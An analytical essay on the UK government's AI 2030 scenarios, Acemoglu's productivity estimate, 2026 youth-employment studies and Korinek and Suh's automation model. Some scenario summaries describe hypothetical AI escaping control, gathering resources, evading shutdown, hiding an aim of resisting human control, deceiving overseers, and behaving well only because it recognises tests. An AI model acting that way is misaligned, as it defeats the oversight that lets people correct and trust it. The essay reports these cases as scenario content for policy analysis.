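| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
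| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the narrative gives it a 3.)

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because of limits in computing power, specialised data and current designs. AI share prices fall in 2028, many start-ups close, and UK growth dips without a recession. Employers allow AI little autonomy because they worry about errors, legal liability and public hostility. Job losses mostly affect junior staff who do routine work in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy, and some firms just hire fewer people. People who lose their jobs often have to accept much lower pay. The large technology companies survive, competition shifts to price, and open-weight models catch up somewhat. Before elections, hostile states use AI agents on a large scale to hold persuasive conversations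 with voters online, which erodes trust in democratic processes.

AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but progress slows because an international conflict disrupts the chip supply. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which are cheaper and need less computing power. Many companies and countries compete at the forefront, and Chinese models become the default outside the US and Europe. Firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. These workers generally find other jobs, but often for much less money. Criminals and states use AI to run cyberattacks that last for weeks. Occasionally an AI system escapes its operators' control, gathers resources and evades shutdown.

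The Augmented Growth scenario has a capability score of 3. AI could do most remote work, but laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. Several American companies build the best systems, and open-weight models have closed part of the gap. Earlier accidents and misuse have prompted safety research and common standards among allied countries, so attackers do less damage.

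In Transformation Economy, capability is again 3, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market and open-weight models trail by about 18 months. From 2029 most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half the people they replace find new work. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and weaker consumer spending cancels almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought. Much of the profit goes abroad. Large protests break out, and populist parties campaign against AI, which becomes "the decisive political issue".

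Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score of 5. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the most advanced AI. Close allies get limited access some months later, and the public uses systems about six months behind the best. Unemployment rises above recession levels, but investment and spending by the wealthy keep the economy growing fast. During training, the leading system acquired a hidden aim of resisting human control. The people in charge, afraid of losing an arms race with China, have dismissed warnings and let it run critical systems.

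The Government Office for Science describes election interference only in Slow Burn, the mildest scenario. The office concentrates on the most pressing problems in each narrative and warns that a problem mentioned in one may occur in all five, so the omission from the other four does not mean that more capable AI would threaten elections less. At a capability score of 3, AI understands people well enough to sustain working relationships with them, so it could presumably persuade voters at least as well as the AI in Slow Burn. The office evidently judges that the lowest level of capability is enough for election interference, but the five narratives don't show whether interference would grow with capability.

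### Equal capability, different outcomes

The office describes AI's abilities in Slow Burn and Open Frontier in almost the same words, so the differences in jobs and misuse must have other causes. In Slow Burn, only a small proportion of firms have integrated AI successfully, and it spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier, a sizeable minority have done so, and it spreads about as fast as the internet did. Adoption is faster largely because of cheap open-weight models, which firms can adapt to their own work at little cost and without the scarce computing power needed for the best closed system. Misuse is also greater, because attackers can just as easily remove the models' safeguards and authorities struggle to monitor the copies.

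Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have equally capable AI. About half of businesses have adopted it in Augmented Growth, and a majority in Transformation Economy. The scenarios differ more in how employers use it. In Augmented Growth, most firms respond to higher productivity by increasing output, and new jobs appear in overseeing AI. In Transformation Economy, an AI replacement costs far less than an employee, and competition from firms built around AI pushes others to accept the legal risks of using it.

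Job losses do not always rise with AI capability in these scenarios. Open Frontier has the weakest AI but scores 3 for displacement, while Augmented Growth has AI that could do most remote work and scores 2. The office evidently thinks a country with much better AI could lose fewer jobs if people stay involved in the work and demand grows. A ministry that sized its retraining programmes by AI capability alone would overlook those two factors.

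However, these scores are assumptions. The office set displacement directly, as one of six scores, instead of calculating it from capability, access and adoption. The office found both combinations in each pair coherent, but the pairs do not measure how many jobs openness or adoption would eliminate, and every score except capability differs within each pair. Wider access goes with more displacement at a capability score of 1 but with less at 3, so the pairs support no general claim about openness and jobs. In both pairs, the scenario with more displacement also has higher adoption. This is consistent with adoption driving job losses, but the office already expected that link when it set the scores.

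In these scenarios, keeping the best systems in a few hands is not enough to prevent misuse, and good security does not require it. Transformation Economy has the most concentrated market of the five, yet serious misuse persists because open-weight models 18 months behind the best are still powerful enough to help attackers. Augmented Growth has wider access but better security, which the office attributes to safety research and international standards.

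The office gives Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy the same capability score, 3, but the technology also differs between them. Firms in Augmented Growth cannot get all the computing power they want, while in Transformation Economy more efficient algorithms and new supplies of chips and energy have made AI much cheaper to run. Some of the extra job losses in Transformation Economy may therefore come from cheaper AI. If AI can do most remote work only from 2029, employers have at most two years to reorganise before the end of 2030. The office acknowledges that Transformation Economy requires adoption at an unprecedented pace.

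The comparison is useful to ministers because the UK has little say over how capable American and Chinese models become, but can influence some of what separates the scenarios. It could change who is liable for an AI's mistakes, require a person to approve certain decisions, or make it easier to build data centres. The office kept new UK policy out of both Transformation Economy and Augmented Growth, so the departments that use the scenarios would have to judge whether any such measure would turn the first into something like the second.

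### Why Take-Off does not isolate the effect of capability

Take-Off combines the highest capability with the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a department's plan for defending against cyberattacks fails in Take-Off, the department cannot tell whether it failed because AI was so capable, because the AI was hiding its aims or because governments were racing each other. The same plan might cope with equally capable AI that did what its operators wanted.

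In an annex on how the six uncertainties affect one another, the Government Office for Science gives reasons to expect these features together. It argues that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and lag further when progress is fast. It also argues that powerful AI encourages an arms race. These reasons do not make the combination inevitable, and the office adds that powerful systems or poor security could also push countries to cooperate, which is roughly what happens in Augmented Growth after some dangerous incidents.

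In the annex, the office also expects poor security to limit job losses, because people are likely to supervise insecure AI more closely and give it less autonomy. Yet Take-Off has both the worst security and the most job losses. In its narrative, the AI deceives its overseers, accidents look like isolated events, repairs seem to work, and pressure from the arms race outweighs the remaining doubts. The job losses may therefore depend on deception and rivalry as well as on what the AI can do.

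Comparing Take-Off with Transformation Economy does not settle the matter. Capability rises from 3 in Transformation Economy to 5 in Take-Off, but displacement rises only from 4 to 5, and in both scenarios half of the people AI replaces find new work. The biggest difference is in economic growth, which is weak in Transformation Economy and as fast as in the post-war boom in Take-Off. Greater capability could explain some of this, since AI speeds up science. But the office also assumes a boom in UK investment in AI infrastructure in Take-Off, and a flow of profits to foreign AI companies in Transformation Economy.

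The first edition, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), allowed a better comparison because two of its scenarios had a capability score of 5. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into powerful autonomous agents. Anyone can obtain them, safety is poor, and terrorist groups start using them to develop biological weapons. Overall use stays low, at 2. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a large company sells access to a system that it calls AGI and that has passed the agreed safety checks. Safety scores 4 and use scores 5. Net job losses are limited, and some employers shorten the working week, but evaluators worry that the system behaves well because it recognises their tests.

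A department could learn from the two earlier scenarios that equally capable AI might be openly available or closely held, and little used or used everywhere. In 2026 the office merged them into Take-Off because they overlapped. The current set therefore has no scenario in which the most capable AI is mostly safe or openly available. In Take-Off, notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models.

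### How the office chose the scenarios and revised them

GO-Science produced the first set quickly, in time for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It identified 27 specific uncertainties through research and workshops, and grouped them into five broad ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It then defined two extreme outcomes for each of the five, which gives 32 possible combinations.

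GO-Science next compared every outcome with every other and eliminated combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which left thirteen. Experts then voted to help pick five that were sufficiently "diverse and interesting". GO-Science deliberately left out any largely favourable future because it wanted every scenario to present policymakers with difficult problems. The number of bad outcomes in the 2023 set therefore reflects how GO-Science designed it.

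The experts in 2023 thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access, weak safety and little global cooperation. Neither of the scenarios with top capability in the first edition had all three, since Unpredictable Advanced AI had open access and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge had good safety. The office merged them into Take-Off, which does have all three. That may make Take-Off easier to believe, but it also makes the effects of capability harder to separate from those of access, safety and cooperation.

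For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote the evidence and narratives but kept most of the framework. It also split labour displacement from AI adoption, giving each its own score. A combined score could not have captured the main contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Six uncertainties with two extremes each allow 64 combinations, but the office describes revising the existing five scenarios, with no second round of elimination and voting.

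| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Closest 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow Burn |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Transformation Economy |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Take-Off |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Take-Off, in part |

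Augmented Growth has no predecessor. The office added it to balance the risks in the set with more opportunities. The office also raised the adoption score in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, reasoning that widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI. Choosing a score to fit the outcome is a sensible way to make a scenario coherent, but it means the score is not evidence that the job losses will happen.

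### A lowest score well above the AI of 2026

Capability scores from the two editions are not comparable. In 2023, a score of 1 meant systems limited to "call and response", which answer a request under human oversight. In AI Disappoints, the AI of 2030 still struggles with tasks with several steps, and only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use partly autonomous agents. By June 2026, about four years before the date of the scenarios, the office judged that existing AI was already highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields, which put it above the bottom of the 2023 scale.

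The office therefore shifted its capability scale. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability, while its predecessor, AI "Wild West", scored 3, even though Open Frontier's AI is far stronger. It writes nearly all code and runs cyberattacks for weeks, whereas the AI in the older scenario was notable mainly for producing realistic video, text and cloned voices.

A score of 1 now means AI "substantially more capable" than that of 2026, so none of the five scenarios contains a true plateau. The office argues that even if progress slowed sharply, companies would find new ways to build AI into products. This is a good reason to expect AI to become more useful, but not to exclude a plateau in the underlying models. Products can improve while the models stay the same, as they do in the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario.

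The lowest trajectory is nevertheless modest for software. Progress slows only after 2028, yet the AI of 2030 does tasks that take people days. Even at the older seven-month doubling time, which the office cites, February's 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 350 hours by the end of 2028, or nearly nine working weeks. The gap would be smaller if the office assumed a success rate much higher than 50%, but it does not give one. By November 2026 the best models could already complete week-long software tasks about half the time, so on this measure AI had reached the office's lowest level for 2030 within about five months.

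In other kinds of work, AI may still be well short of the lowest trajectory, because that trajectory also includes more reliable AI and a basic ability to learn after release. A department that wanted to know what would happen if models stopped improving and only adoption changed would have to write its own scenario. Some voters might welcome such a future. GO-Science reports that when researchers showed the 2023 scenarios to 32 members of the public, the participants preferred AI Disappoints because it avoided the main risks of the others.

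### Capability, adoption and UK policy

The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, since reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. It accepts that capable AI could have low adoption, but no scenario with a capability score above 1 has an adoption score below 4. The 2023 edition included a scenario with capable AI and low adoption, called Unpredictable Advanced AI.

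Low adoption is a realistic possibility. The Government Office for Science reports that only about one in four UK firms used AI as of 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. It also lists five conditions for high adoption and displacement: the supply of chips has to keep growing, AI has to become much cheaper than a worker, the UK has to keep its access to foreign models, organisations have to change how they work, and regulation or a public backlash must not hinder adoption. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of being met, all five would be met only about a third of the time. Those odds are invented and the conditions are surely connected, but the calculation illustrates how demanding the high-adoption scenarios are.

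Leaving out new UK policy lets departments test their own ideas against each scenario. It also means that the bad outcomes, such as the unemployment in Transformation Economy, are what GO-Science imagines if the UK government does nothing new about them until 2030. GO-Science called government inaction implausible in the first edition. The exclusion is also incomplete, because in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, agree on safety standards for the most capable AI, and the UK could hardly do so without a decision by its government.

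The office gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios. *Three Big Ideas #63*, from The Entrepreneurs Network, defends this, arguing that readers should not focus on the scenario they think most likely, though every scenario must be plausible. But some of the office's general findings are forecasts that suggest certain scenarios are more likely than others. The office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030, which counts against Open Frontier. It also expects AI to become the main source of UK productivity growth, which fits poorly with the minimal economic gains in Slow Burn.

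Departments make similar judgements when they choose scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care, whose work the office presents as a model, assumed high capability and tested its policies only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question for health and care was how the UK would deploy and benefit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. A plan to save staff time with AI could succeed in all three scenarios but fail in Slow Burn, where public opposition keeps AI out of some medical uses.

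## Job and growth estimates based on what AI can do now

The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and explained why. Economists who estimate AI's effect on growth often assume, without saying so, that its capabilities will stay close to a plateau. They make this assumption when they use data from studies of existing AI to estimate growth over the next ten years.

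The best-known example is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

### How Acemoglu calculated the gain

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, when a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. Acemoglu splits each of these into two parts:

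G = E × P × S × L

G is the productivity gain over ten years. E is the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks, meaning those AI could speed up considerably. P is the share of exposed tasks on which using AI will be profitable within ten years. S is the fraction of labour cost that AI saves on those tasks, and L is labour's share of their total cost.

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) sets out the calculation behind Acemoglu's productivity estimate. He assumes that 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI and that 23% of those are profitable to automate, so AI affects tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. He also assumes that AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks and that labour makes up 57% of their total cost, so the total falls by 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's published figure is 0.66%, which implies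 a labour share of about 53%. GDP would grow by more than productivity, because AI also attracts investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts Acemoglu's estimate for GDP growth at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

E and P correspond to capability and adoption in an estimate of job losses, but the formula has no term for how many people lose their jobs. The 4.6% is a share of GDP, so it does not mean that AI would eliminate 4.6% of jobs.

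### Where the inputs fix AI's capability

Acemoglu took the exposure figure from a 2023 study in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues judged which tasks large language models could speed up. GPT-4 was then the newest such model, and Eloundou's team allowed for new software built around it but not for a better model. Keeping E at 19.9% for ten years therefore means that AI in 2034 would help with the same kinds of work as GPT-4 did.

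The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied only computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that a vision system might do, asked people who knew the work how accurate the system would have to be, and compared the cost of building and running it with the wages it would save. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system for this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Of all wages paid for vision tasks, only 23% are for work that would be cheaper to automate.

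That figure describes "today's costs", but Acemoglu uses it for the next ten years. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated how the share would grow as systems became cheaper. Aghion and Bunel read those results as implying that the share would reach about 50% in ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, the recent rate for computing, and about 80% if costs halved every year. The bakery example also fits language models badly, because each firm in the main calculation pays for its own system, whereas one company can train a language model and sell access to millions of customers. Svanberg and colleagues expected automation to spread faster if suppliers sold AI as a service.

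The 27% saving is the average of results from two studies. Customer-service staff became 14% more productive in the first month after they got an AI assistant, and ChatGPT raised productivity on professional writing tasks by 40%. Acemoglu left out a 56% gain for programmers because the task in that study was so narrow. The customer-service gain grew to about 25% within months, which would raise the average to about 33%. More importantly, a person was still doing the work in both studies. AI that completed a task unaided could save most of the labour cost, apart from checking the result. Applying the 27% to the whole decade therefore means assuming that AI remains an assistant throughout.

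### The same formula with larger inputs

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The table keeps labour's share at 57% and varies the other three inputs. Rows two to five use illustrative values, and the last row uses Aghion and Bunel's preferred values.

| Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
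| 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 80% | 27% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 21.9% |
| 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

The second row requires lower costs but no progress in what AI can do. In the third and fourth rows, AI becomes useful for more kinds of work but remains an assistant. In the fifth, AI does most of the work itself, and the gain is about 30 times Acemoglu's.

Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% is about 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. Exposure accounts for a factor of about three. They replaced Acemoglu's 19.9% with 60%, from a study that rated the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. The 60% is a share of employment, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. Depending on which published inputs they use, their estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. This range mostly reflects disagreement about the AI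 of 2023 and its costs, since none of the three exposure studies they drew on tried to predict what later models could do.

They based a second estimate on earlier technologies. The gain would be 0.8 percentage points a year if AI raised productivity growth as much as digital technology did in the United States from the mid-1990s, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. This method assumes that AI will matter about as much as one of those two technologies, rather than that its capability will stay fixed.

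The largest gain the formula can give is also limited to 57%, labour's whole share of costs, which it would reach if AI did every task in the economy at no cost. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and becomes unreliable long before that point. Studying full automation requires a different kind of model, such as Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model of wages during the transition to it.

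### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks from people, helping people do their remaining tasks better, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His 0.66% estimate covers only the first two. Acemoglu told MIT of the new tasks, "I don't think we know those yet." That is a reason not to put a number on them, but leaving them out of the formula has the same effect as setting their contribution to zero.

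Aghion and Bunel point out that automating the production of goods and services raises productivity once, until every firm has adopted the technology, while automating the production of ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. They could not measure the effect on ideas, so they left it out and called their estimate of 0.68 points a possible lower bound. They also warn that the few large companies that control data and computing power could reduce the gain by keeping out new competitors, as they believe happened after the digital boom.

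Acemoglu's strongest argument for caution is that the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to measure. In other work, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, the right decision depends on context and the result is hard to score. He expected smaller savings there, so he lowered his estimate to less than 0.53%. The distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up fairly well, but by late 2026 the checkable work AI could do had grown from short exercises to week-long software projects and research mathematics. The easy group is now much larger than Acemoglu's inputs allow for.

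### Other forecasts that assume no further progress

The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (October 2025) compared the assumptions behind published forecasts and found that many others also in effect assume no further AI progress. For example, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast of 0.15 points starts from an estimate that 40% of labour income is exposed to automation. In listing the assumptions behind the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 points, Cunningham repeatedly entered "not discussed".

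The OECD's economists forecast mainly adoption. *Miracle or Myth?* combines existing measurements of AI's effect on particular tasks with likely future adoption rates, and estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. A later paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, uses three scenarios and updated adoption paths, and estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. These estimates are several times Acemoglu's, which shows how much adoption matters even when the measured gain on each task comes from existing AI.

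One defence of such estimates is that firms adopt technology slowly. Factories took about thirty years to benefit from electricity, because owners had to replace the central drive shaft with a motor for each machine and rearrange the building. If firms need ten years to reorganise around AI, output in 2034 depends mostly on the AI of 2024. The comparison with electricity is weaker for software, because a firm that has connected a model to its files and procedures can often switch to a better one without reorganising again. Improvements made in 2030 could then affect output within a year or two.

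Readers can therefore treat these figures as forecasts for a world in which AI stays near its 2023 or 2024 level. They may be accurate for that world, but AI has since passed that level, so they no longer describe the most likely case. They may still happen to match growth in the next few years because firms adopt AI slowly.

### Barr's three scenarios

Barr's 2025 speech had two scenarios. In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr added a third, in which progress stalls, and compared all three with the evidence so far.

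In the gradual adoption scenario, AI spreads about as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the personal computer, or a bit faster. Productivity grows at least as strongly as in the late 1990s. Some occupations disappear and others emerge, but slowly enough for many workers to retrain. Unemployment may rise a little for a while, and real wages grow.

In the "jobless boom" scenario, AI capabilities grow exponentially and firms adopt AI extremely quickly. AI agents replace people in many professional and service jobs, and robots and self-driving vehicles replace them in manufacturing and transport. The remaining work is in skilled trades, a few highly skilled roles and jobs where customers want a human. Unemployment rises sharply, and later many people leave the labour force because nobody will employ them. The economy grows very fast, so the government's main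 problem is how to share the gains.

Capabilities stall in the third scenario, perhaps because companies run out of training data, electricity or capital. AI handles easy tasks but not complex projects, and its boost to productivity is small and fades. Workers keep their jobs, but investors may lose heavily. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If demand for AI is too low to repay this debt, the result could resemble the railway bankruptcies of the 1890s or the bond defaults that followed the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the early 2000s.

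However, lenders could lose money even if AI keeps improving, because firms might adopt it too slowly for AI revenue to repay the loans on time. Barr mentions a mismatch in timing between building data centres and putting AI to use. Gradual adoption may therefore be good for workers but bad for lenders who expected a boom.

Barr judged that the research so far was "more consistent with scenario 1", gradual adoption, but that it did not rule out the more extreme scenarios. He based this on small effects on total employment, early signs of harm to young workers, and surveys in which firms that used AI planned retraining more often than layoffs. In December 2025, 17% of American businesses, and about 30% of those with more than 250 employees, told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

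This is a reasonable description of what had happened by early 2026, but we can infer little from it about AI's capability trajectory. In Barr's jobless boom scenario, capability and adoption both grow quickly, and in the third scenario both stall. None of the scenarios combines rapid capability progress with gradual adoption, although that combination most closely matches 2025 and 2026. Evidence that firms adopted AI gradually counts against the jobless boom having already begun, but it doesn't show that capability is growing slowly.

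### What has happened to employment

The American labour market as a whole showed no sign of mass displacement by late 2026. Unemployment was 4.2% in September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026). Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its August and September figures by a combined 84,000 (PBS News, *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns*, 2026). But *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may appear as slower hiring, which the unemployment rate can miss.

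The most prominent evidence for this comes from data from the payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment of these young workers in the highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones since the release of ChatGPT, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and is largest in occupations where AI is used to automate tasks instead of to help people do them. Experienced workers show no such gap.

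The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the pattern is specific to the AI period. They used public data on industries in 21 American states and calculated

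R = [ln(Yₑ) − ln(Yₒ)] − [ln(Oₑ) − ln(Oₒ)]

Here Y is the employment of workers aged 22 to 24, O is that of workers aged 35 to 44, and the subscripts e and o stand for exposed and other industries. R falls when employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries, shrinks more for young workers than for older ones. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, R fell by 0.178, a relative loss of about 16% for young workers.

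Meng and Chen made the same calculation for earlier recessions. R fell by 0.168 after 2001 and by 0.193 after 2008, long before generative AI. Young people often suffer most when employers stop hiring, and Barr noted that American job creation was close to zero during 2025. The recent fall was unusual compared with periods without a downturn, and older workers in exposed industries did not lose jobs this time, although they had in the earlier recessions. So AI may have contributed, but a weak hiring market could produce much of the same pattern. In a second data set, based on a household survey up to September 2026, R fell by 0.127 on one method and by only 0.020 on another.

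Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. They chose that summer because it might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with the previous four summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

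These results are compatible. The payroll data measure how many young people work in exposed occupations, so a graduate who fails to become a programmer but finds another kind of job would add to the ADP gap without adding to unemployment.

Evidence from other countries and from individual firms is also mixed. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but fewer contracts had ended too. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Meng and Chen cite research that found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, no such decline linked to adoption in Denmark, and more hiring of junior software engineers at firms that adopted GitHub's coding assistant. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, reported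 in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), found no clear link between AI use and employment.

### What the employment data can distinguish

Data up to mid-2026 come from workplaces that mostly used AI from 2025 or earlier, often as a trial or only for a few tasks. Small effects on employment could therefore reflect limited capability, limited adoption, or employers choosing to produce more rather than cut jobs. Employment totals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

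Like Acemoglu's estimate, the studies also partly hold AI capability fixed. Both the ADP study and Meng and Chen sort jobs mainly by exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, which are based on GPT-4. If a newer model can do work that GPT-4 could not, the people who do that work still count as "less exposed", so any jobs they lose would narrow the measured gap instead of widening it. An alternative measure based on how people use Anthropic's Claude has the same problem, because it counts only tasks that the older scores marked as feasible.

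How much the evidence should change anyone's view depends on what each scenario predicted for 2026. As an invented example, suppose someone gives gradual adoption a 70% chance and a jobless boom by 2030 a 30% chance. They think small effects by mid-2026 had a 95% chance under gradual adoption and an 80% chance under the boom, because a boom would probably start late in the decade. Seeing small effects then raises the probability of gradual adoption only to about 73%. If they had expected the boom to be under way by 2026, and so gave small effects only a 10% chance under that scenario, the same evidence would raise the probability of gradual adoption to about 96%.

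The 2026 studies are strong evidence that AI had not yet replaced large numbers of experienced workers, but only weak evidence about 2030. The ADP gap widened from 15% to 19%, which could be due to more capable AI, wider use of the same AI, or a hiring market that stayed weak.

Researchers could learn more by linking each firm's use of AI to its later hiring. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink) uses data from 41 countries to separate two effects of adopting AI. Adoption can raise a firm's productivity, which can lead it to hire more people, and it can change which tasks the firm needs particular workers to do. To test a capability trajectory, researchers would also have to record which model each firm used and how long the model worked without human help. If firms with similar levels of adoption cut more jobs after switching to a more capable model, better AI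 would be the likely cause.

The Federal Reserve has a practical use for this information. Barr noted that lower interest rates can help in an ordinary downturn but cannot restore jobs that technology has permanently removed, and that officials may struggle to tell the two situations apart as they happen. Meng and Chen's comparison with past recessions suggests that data on total employment by age and industry will not be enough to distinguish them.

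## Korinek and Suh's model of wages on the way to full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages in an economy where AI does most or all of the work, a case that Acemoglu's formula does not cover. Each scenario explicitly assumes a path for the share of tasks that machines can do, and the model uses it to calculate output and wages over time.

### Tasks, the automation frontier and capital

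Korinek and Suh divide human work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and reading students' expressions. The tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs for each. By this measure, arithmetic is simple and walking over uneven ground is complex, though most people find walking easier.

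The set of tasks in the model never changes. A new occupation such as prompt engineering only combines old tasks in a new way, so new occupations do not create work that machines cannot do. This is a strong assumption, since many economists expect new tasks to keep people employed.

An automation frontier, I, rises exponentially, as computing power has. Below the frontier, machines and people do every task equally well. Above it, only people can do the work. Firms combine all the tasks into output, Y:

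Y = A × [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the amount of work done on tasks of complexity i, and A is overall productivity. Φ describes how complexity is distributed across tasks. Φ(I), written Φ from here on, is the share of tasks below the frontier. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set σ below 1, which makes tasks complements. For example, a restaurant with many cooks and no waiters serves few meals.

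### When labour stops being scarce

Suppose people do only the tasks that machines cannot. The capital stock K, which includes computers, robots and factories, is spread over the automated share Φ, and the labour force L over the remaining share 1 − Φ. Output becomes

Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Labour is scarce as long as each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour, which is the case when

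K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

While the condition holds, the wage, w, is higher than R, the amount that a unit of capital earns in a year. If automation advances so far that the condition fails, some workers can no longer find human-only work at that higher wage. They move to automated tasks, where they compete with machines that do the same work. The wage falls to the return on capital, so that w = R = A, and output becomes A × (K + L).

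The condition does not depend on the elasticity σ. Even if human-only tasks were completely indispensable, workers would lose their wage premium once there were more than enough people to do those tasks.

### A numerical example of the race

Automation pushes the economy towards that threshold, and capital accumulation pushes it away. Korinek and Suh's own parameters show how the race works. They set A and σ at 0.5, L at 1 and K at 4.6, and start with 60.8% of tasks automated. They chose the last two values to give labour 66% of income, so the 60.8% is not a measurement of what machines can do. When σ is 0.5, the formulas simplify to

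Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]

w = (1/A) × [(1−Φ) × Y/L]²

Initial output is therefore 2.14 and the wage is 1.40. The table shows the results of the formulas at higher levels of automation. The last column gives values for the case where automation stops at the level shown and households keep investing until an extra unit of capital is no longer worth its cost.

| Tasks automated | Wage if capital stays at 4.6 | Capital needed to keep the wage at 1.40 | Wage once capital has fully adjusted |
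|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 1.40 | 4.6 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 5.5 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 8.1 | 4.16 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0.50 | no amount is enough | 0.50 |

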